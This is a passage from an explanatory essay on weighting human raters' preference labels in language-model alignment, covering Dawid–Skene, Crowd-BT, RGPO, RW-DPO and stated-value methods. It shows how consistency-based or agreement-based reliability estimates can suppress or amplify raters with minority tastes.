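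Asking a third time doesn't help distinguish the two accounts, because under both, raters would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. With four askings, the figure would be 44% if raters have firm preferences on some pairs and toss a coin on the rest, and 41% if their preferences are mild. Detecting that difference would take about 1,200 pairs, each shown to a rater four times.

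## Algorithms that weight raters by estimated reliability

Showing raters the same pair several times is expensive, so most algorithms that weight raters estimate reliability from other people's labels for the same items, which many datasets already contain. They give more weight to raters who usually agree with the inferred answer. This makes sense when each item has a right answer, but when there is no right answer, a rater with settled but unusual tastes can look unreliable.

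### Error rates without an answer key

The method comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate for entries in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answers. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the true answers and estimates each observer's error rate by comparing their entries with that guess. It then uses the error rates to work out the most probable answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

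Suppose one doctor is currently estimated to be right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first records that a patient has an allergy, and the other two record no allergy. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, an allergy is four times as probable as no allergy (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 against 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), even though two of the three doctors recorded none. The next round gives "allergy" a weight of 80% for this patient when it re-estimates each doctor's error rate.

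The calculation assumes that the doctors make their mistakes independently. If the two less accurate doctors shared a misconception, they would agree because of it, and the algorithm could count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Raters who all pick the longer response would raise each other's estimated reliability in the same way.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted the method to choices between two items. Their model, Crowd-BT, adds one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry model. This number, η, is the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference:

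P(rater picks x over y) = η·σ(d) + (1 − η)·σ(−d)

Here d is the difference between the items' scores, which is the same for every rater. A rater with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A rater with η = 0.5, whom Chen and colleagues call a spammer, picks either item with equal probability whatever d is, so their labels don't affect the estimated scores. A rater with η near 0 is "malicious" or poorly informed, and the model reverses their labels.

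If we replace every η with 1 − η and reverse all the scores, every probability in the formula stays the same. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, in which a person who pursues a goal behaves identically to a person who has the opposite goal and acts against it. Chen and colleagues deal with it by starting from the assumption that every rater is right, which normally leads to the solution that most raters agree with.

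The model was designed for tasks such as ranking web pages by relevance or texts by reading difficulty, where someone who usually disagrees with everyone else has probably misunderstood the instructions. It has no category for a rater who understands a question like which of two poems is more moving, but has different taste.

### How RGPO works

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply Dawid and Skene's method to training language models. They call their version Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

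RGPO reduces every label to a vote for x, a vote for y or a tie, and assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference, which can also be a tie. For each rater, it estimates a three-by-three error table. Each row corresponds to one possible true preference and gives the probabilities that the rater will answer x, y or tie. As in the medical version, the algorithm alternates between inferring the true preferences and updating the tables.

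A rater's reliability score is the average of their probabilities of being right when x is truly better, when y is truly better and when the two are truly tied. A rater who is right 80%, 70% and 30% of the time in those cases scores 0.6. A rater who guesses at random or always picks x scores about 0.33. A rater who never reports a tie can't score above 0.67, even if they are right about every other pair, so the score penalizes people for being decisive.

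The most probable true preference becomes the training label, and RGPO discards the pairs it infers to be ties. It then gives each remaining pair a weight that depends on how far the raters agreed. If P is the share of votes for x, with each vote weighted by its rater's reliability and ties left out, then

s = 1 + P·log₂P + (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½·(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where λ is a constant that the developer sets. The agreement measure s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. If five equally reliable raters split 3 to 2, s is only 0.03. With λ = 1, this pair gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous one gets 0.88. No pair can get less than 0.5, so the weighting is fairly gentle.

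Huang and colleagues' scores seem to account only partly for difficulty, despite their claim that raters aren't penalized for labelling many ambiguous pairs. RGPO can classify an ambiguous pair as a tie, but the error tables don't include a pair's difficulty, so a rater who happens to get the closest calls will still tend to look less accurate.

### What RGPO improves

The researchers tested RGPO with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. DPO, the method that MixDPO adapts, doesn't use a separate reward model. They trained two small language models on the MultiPref dataset. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to difficult questions with those of an early version of GPT-4.

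| Method | Llama-3, without RGPO | Llama-3, with RGPO | Qwen2.5, without RGPO | Qwen2.5, with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% |

Adding a second dataset, HelpSteer2, and another benchmark brings the number of such comparisons to 36. RGPO did better in 32 of them and worse in the other four, which all used Qwen2.5. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. Some of the largest improvements only partly reversed the damage from failed training. On HelpSteer2, for example, SimPO alone reduced Llama-3's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back to 26.1%.

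The method usually helps, but this may have little to do with identifying reliable raters. RGPO classified 29.0% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% when every vote counted equally, so it trained on almost a fifth fewer pairs. Simply removing the pairs that raters felt least sure about raised DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain.

HelpSteer2 provides another reason for doubt because it doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated all the labels in the first position as one person's, all those in the second as another's, and so on. They argue that the positions still capture real differences in how people label. But if the method works without rater identities, its main benefit may come from removing contested pairs.

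The scores for MultiPref averaged 0.65. Raters who scored below 0.4 had mostly labelled very few pairs, so the algorithm had too little data to estimate their reliability. A developer who dropped everyone with a low score would lose many people just because they had labelled few pairs.

### A steady dissenter

RGPO's reliability score measures agreement with an inferred consensus rather than repeat consistency, and the two measures can rank raters in opposite orders. Suppose five raters judge many pairs of responses. In half the pairs, one response is more accurate, and in the other half, one is friendlier and the other more formal. Four raters pick the more accurate response 80% of the time and the friendlier one 80% of the time. The fifth, D, always picks the more accurate response and the more formal one.

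D's repeat consistency is 100%, and everyone else's is 68%. But if nobody reports ties, Dawid and Skene's method will infer that the true preferences are for accuracy and friendliness. It will estimate that the other four are right 80% of the time and that D is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. D's labels then have no effect on the inferred answers, even for the accuracy questions, where D is the best judge of the five. If all the pairs were about tone, D's estimated accuracy would be 0, and the algorithm would treat each of D's votes for the formal response as perfect evidence for the friendly one.

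The table shows what this does to the learned reward for friendliness.

| Training labels | Share favouring the friendly response | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote separately | 64% | 0.6 |
| The majority of the five raters on each pair | 82% | 1.5 |
| The inferred true preference, with ties dropped | 97% | 3.4 |

A fifth of the raters firmly want formal responses, but a reward model fitted to the inferred preferences would reflect almost none of that preference. A majority vote on each pair already hides much of the disagreement. Dawid and Skene's method hides most of the rest, because D no longer decides the pairs on which the other four are split.

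Huang and colleagues write that their latent preference only summarizes conflicting labels and isn't meant to force a single correct answer. But the calculation treats any departure from it as an error. Neither benchmark would show whether the model's answers suited people like D less, since both measure how often its answers win overall. A better test would set aside some labels from the lowest-scoring raters who had labeled many examples, and check whether RGPO made the trained model worse at predicting those labels.

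### Counting consistency twice

A developer could avoid penalizing D by measuring reliability through repeated questions. But D would then have a very steep slope, β, and the algorithm would give D too much weight. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives each user their own noise level in a model closely related to Bradley–Terry, and argues that less reliable users should have less influence on the final ranking. The effect of such a model is easiest to see if we already know the slopes.

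Let r be the reward difference between x and y that the developer is fitting. Training maximizes the log-likelihood, to which a rater with slope β adds ln σ(β·r) by voting for x or ln σ(−β·r) by voting for y. When r is near zero, the derivatives of these terms with respect to r are about β/2 and −β/2, so each vote pushes r up or down in proportion to the rater's slope.

In the opening example, rater A gave x a net lead of 96.4 in 100 picks and each B gave y a net lead of 24.5, so A outweighed three Bs when every vote counted equally. Suppose everyone's utility gap is one unit, A's slope is 4 and each B's slope is 0.5. If each vote is multiplied by the rater's slope, A's lead becomes 96.4 × 4 = 386 and each B's becomes 24.5 × 0.5 = 12.2, so A outweighs 31 Bs.

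A's steadiness counts twice. A's votes rarely cancel out, which gives A about four times a B's influence, and the slope then gives each of those votes eight times the weight of a B's. Together, these let A outweigh 31 Bs. If everyone cares equally, choosing x benefits one person by one unit and harms 31 people by one unit each. Even if A's steadiness came entirely from caring eight times as much, A's stake would only equal the combined stakes of eight Bs.

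As with the steady and distracted raters, the weighting is correct if all raters share the same preference and differ only in how noisy their choices are. If we know that the better response leads by one unit, and A picks x while seven Bs pick y, the log-odds are 4 − 7 × 0.5 = 0.5 in favour of x, even though only one of the eight raters picked it.

A developer can check whether raters share a preference by having them label many similar pairs. If they do, A and the Bs should favor the same type, with the Bs favoring it less consistently. If 31 Bs each label 100 such pairs and pick the y type 62% of the time, the result is more than 13 standard errors from an even split, so noise can't explain it. The Bs want something different from A, and multiplying votes by slopes would only impose A's preference on them.

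Most of these 32 people would have favoured y on most pairs, so if the developer had estimated reliability from agreement instead, A would have looked malicious and the algorithm would have reversed A's votes. The same person can outvote 31 others or have their votes counted against their own preference, depending on how the developer measures reliability.

### When a noisy rater is the better one to ask

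Even when raters do share a preference, a noisy rater's answers can reveal the size of a utility gap where a very steady rater's reveal only its direction, as in the earlier comparison of teachers with slopes of 1 and 50. For a rater with slope β and a gap of d, the information that one label provides about d is

β²·p·(1 − p), where p = σ(β·d)

For a given gap d between two responses, a label provides the most information about the gap's size when β·d is about 2.4, at which point the rater picks the better response 92% of the time. If the gap is one unit, a label from A provides almost five times as much information as a label from B. If the gap is three units, A picks the same response almost every time, and a label from B provides nearly 400 times as much information as one from A.

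An example from Freedman and colleagues shows why the size of the gap between two values can matter. A program recommends conferences to someone who values application papers at 8, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, so its average value is 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers and averages 5.6, so the program should recommend the first. If the person valued benchmark papers at 7, the second conference would average 7.2 and be the better choice.

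The program can learn these values by asking professors to compare types of paper. A professor with a slope of 50 would always rank application papers first, benchmark papers second and theory papers third in both cases, so their answers couldn't show which conference is better. A professor with a slope of 0.01 would also help little, because they would prefer application papers to benchmark papers 50.7% of the time in one case and 50.2% in the other, and telling these apart would take tens of thousands of questions. A professor with a slope between these two would be much more useful.

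*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* tests its method of choosing teachers in a restaurant simulation with 21 teachers whose slopes range from 0 to 4. The algorithm tends to start with steep teachers, who quickly show which features are good or bad, and later turns to noisier ones to learn how much each feature matters. Over 100 questions, the method worked better than always asking the steepest teacher or choosing one at random.

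The algorithm is given every teacher's slope in advance, and all the teachers have the same tastes. The researchers leave for future work the case of teachers who disagree about which restaurants are best. If tastes did differ, one teacher might waver because she likes two restaurants almost equally, and another might give the opposite answer because he has a different preference, but the algorithm would treat both as information about one shared reward.

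### Weighting comparisons instead of people

D was an excellent judge of accuracy, so giving all of D's labels the same weight wastes information. Liu and colleagues describe methods that let a rater's slope vary with the type of question, which would allow D's accuracy labels to count in full. They also describe methods that predict the slope from a rater's background. These are riskier because people with less schooling often choose less consistently, so a slope based on schooling would reduce the influence of even the careful raters among them.

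Other algorithms weight each comparison separately, regardless of who labeled it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, or RW-DPO (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), replaces each rater's η in the Crowd-BT formula with a weight w for each comparison. The algorithm accepts a label when w is 1, ignores it when w is ½ and reverses it when w is 0. Because every comparison has its own weight, the algorithm could discount or reverse any label, so it includes a penalty for lowering w. The penalty keeps w at exactly 1 when the language model being trained ranks the two responses as the label does, or ranks them the other way by only a small margin. If the model ranks them the other way by a large margin, w falls.

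The researchers trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons after randomly reversing some labels. The table shows how often another reward model preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie.

| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
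| None | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO handles random errors well, even though it isn't very good at finding them. It lowered the weights of about 30% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At most half of the labels it down-weighted were wrong.

Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Luo and colleagues prove that even if we knew the true reward difference d, and a label was equally likely to be genuine or reversed, we would misclassify it with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|). For a difference of one unit, this is 27%. We can reliably detect a reversal from a single label only when the difference is very large.

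Because the researchers reversed labels at random, a label that contradicted the model was more likely than average to be wrong. In real data, such a label may come from someone whose tastes the model hasn't learned. RW-DPO would keep D's accuracy labels at full weight, which is better than giving all of D's labels the same weight. But it would tend to give less weight to D's labels on tone, along with those of everyone else who prefers formality. It can't detect that D gives the same answer every time, because it doesn't record which labels are D's.

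Luo and colleagues' theory also requires the first round of training to point in roughly the right direction. They warn that this can fail when a minority of labels are reversed and the reversals depend on some feature of the comparisons. Minority tastes usually depend on features such as tone or length.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge to decide which labels to trust. One of their examples is a famous problem about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because the second group includes the first. The judge estimates the probability D_f that a rater's choice reflects such a bias, and the slope for that comparison becomes

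β = σ(k·(θ − D_f))

where θ sets the level of suspicion at which the slope has fallen to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. The judge looks at the response the rater chose, not only at the question. Someone who gets the Linda problem right therefore keeps a high slope, although the question misleads most people.

The researchers built training data in which three out of four labels favored the biased answer over the correct one. A model trained on this data with a fixed slope answered only 1.8% of test questions correctly, down from 42.4% before this training. With variable slopes, it answered 67.6% correctly. Since each label counts in proportion to its slope, the correct answer can win only if the judge gives biased labels, on average, less than a third of the weight of correct ones.

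The result therefore depends heavily on the judge, whose assessments in effect replaced most of the raters' labels. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed-slope training. For the four types where the judge did little better than chance, accuracy was at most one point higher.

This is reasonable for probability puzzles, where the judge can be right and most people wrong. It is harder to defend when a rater prefers the more reassuring of two answers about an illness, because that preference could be a bias or a considered view about how to talk to frightened people. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

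### Modelling raters separately

Developers can avoid treating disagreement as error by learning a separate reward for each rater or group of raters. Liu and colleagues describe a model in which the reward depends on both the response and the person:

r = vᵀΘφ

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the response, v is a list of numbers describing the rater, and Θ is a table showing how much each of the rater's characteristics changes the value they place on each feature of the response. The model restricts Θ so that a small number of patterns accounts for most differences in taste. This lets it learn from raters who have each labelled only a few pairs.

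Such a model could learn that D likes formal answers and the others like friendly ones. If the finished system can adapt to each user, D can get formal answers, and nobody has to decide whose taste should prevail. But some choices apply to everyone, such as whether a system should answer a dangerous question, and for those choices the developer has to combine the separate rewards.

Separate models don't remove the ambiguity of β·d. In the example with A and the Bs, A's fitted difference is 4 in favour of x, and each B's is 0.5 in favour of y. The table shows how many Bs balance A under different methods when everyone's true gap is the same size.

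| Method | Bs needed to balance A |
|---|---|
| One reward model, votes multiplied by slope | 31.5 |
| Separate rewards, averaged | 8 |
| One reward model, equal votes | 3.9 |
| Separate rewards, rescaled to the same spread and averaged | 1 |

Modeling raters separately and then taking a simple average of their rewards could make the problem worse. It gives A more influence than ordinary pooled training does, because in pooled training the S-shaped curve flattens, which limits how far a very steady rater can push the result. Rescaling the rewards avoids this, but it assumes that everyone cares equally overall.

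Liu and colleagues regard the choice of what to estimate as the main statistical problem here. The target could be the average person's utility, a subgroup's, each individual's, or a compromise that no group finds too bad. Better estimates of reliability don't determine which of these a developer should want.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

A developer who wants to learn how much people care can ask them. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) had five labellers judge more than 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, the labellers picked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. The labellers reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than just picking a response.

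The paper begins with a proof that a person's choices between responses aren't enough to identify which model that person thinks is better. Suppose one language model gives better medical advice, another has better spelling, and the two are otherwise identical. Two people could agree about which response is better in every case but disagree about which model is better overall, because one cares more about medicine and the other about spelling. No algorithm that uses only their identical choices could find the right model for both people.

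The proof assumes choices are free of noise. Whitfill and Slocum argue that noise wouldn't fix the problem in practice, because nearly everyone would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would score correcting either one about equally.

They instead train the language model so that its implied reward differences match the stated amounts. In one test, labellers could say directly which of two simple models they preferred, because the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone.

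With a full-sized training run, the two methods predicted the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers gave more weight to the pairs with higher stated values, training on the amounts did better (56.7% against 52.8%). It did worse where the responses differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%). A developer should expect roughly this pattern from a method that concentrates on what people say matters most.

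Asking raters to state amounts also weakens the link between consistency and influence. Suppose a rater values y at $3 more than x but judges erratically, and over four occasions bids $7 for y, $2 for x, $5 for y and $2 for y. Counted as votes, these bids split three to one, so noise has halved y's net lead from four votes to two, but the average bid is still $3 in favour of y. The average reflects the rater's preference as long as the errors cancel out, which they may not do if the rater bids without reading.

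Noise can still re-enter through the adjustment for different scales. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. If a rater's true values have a standard deviation of $10 and random errors add another $10, the combined standard deviation is about $14, and the adjustment shrinks the rater's true preferences by 29% compared with a steady rater's. This is a minor issue for Whitfill and Slocum, because they are trying to learn what the developer wants rather than balance the interests of different people. Anyone using bids to compare raters would again give steady people extra weight.

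The amounts were also hypothetical, and using real money would favour richer people. Giving people a fixed budget would avoid favouring the rich. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate their idea with a budget that people divide among all the prompts, but they leave testing this to future work.

Suppose A prefers x to y, three Bs prefer y, and each of the four gets 100 points to spread over the same ten pairs. If everyone puts 10 points on this pair, y wins by 30 points to 10, however steadily A prefers x. If A puts 40 points on it instead, x wins by 40 to 30, but A has only 60 points left for the other nine pairs. A can therefore outweigh the three Bs on a pair that matters a great deal to A, but not on every pair.

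The fixed total is an ethical choice rather than a measurement of how much each rater cares, so someone who cares more than others about all ten pairs cannot show it. Raters may also bid strategically, for instance by bidding less on pairs they expect to win anyway, and a noisy rater's careless bids use up points needed for real preferences.

Raters also usually label different pairs, which creates a more practical difficulty. Someone whose batch contains one dangerous medical answer and nine trivial differences can put almost all their points on the medical answer, while someone with ten dangerous answers has to divide the points among them. The reward model would then learn that the same medical mistake matters much more in the first batch than in the second. If every batch included a few of the same pairs, the developer could detect this and adjust the budgets.
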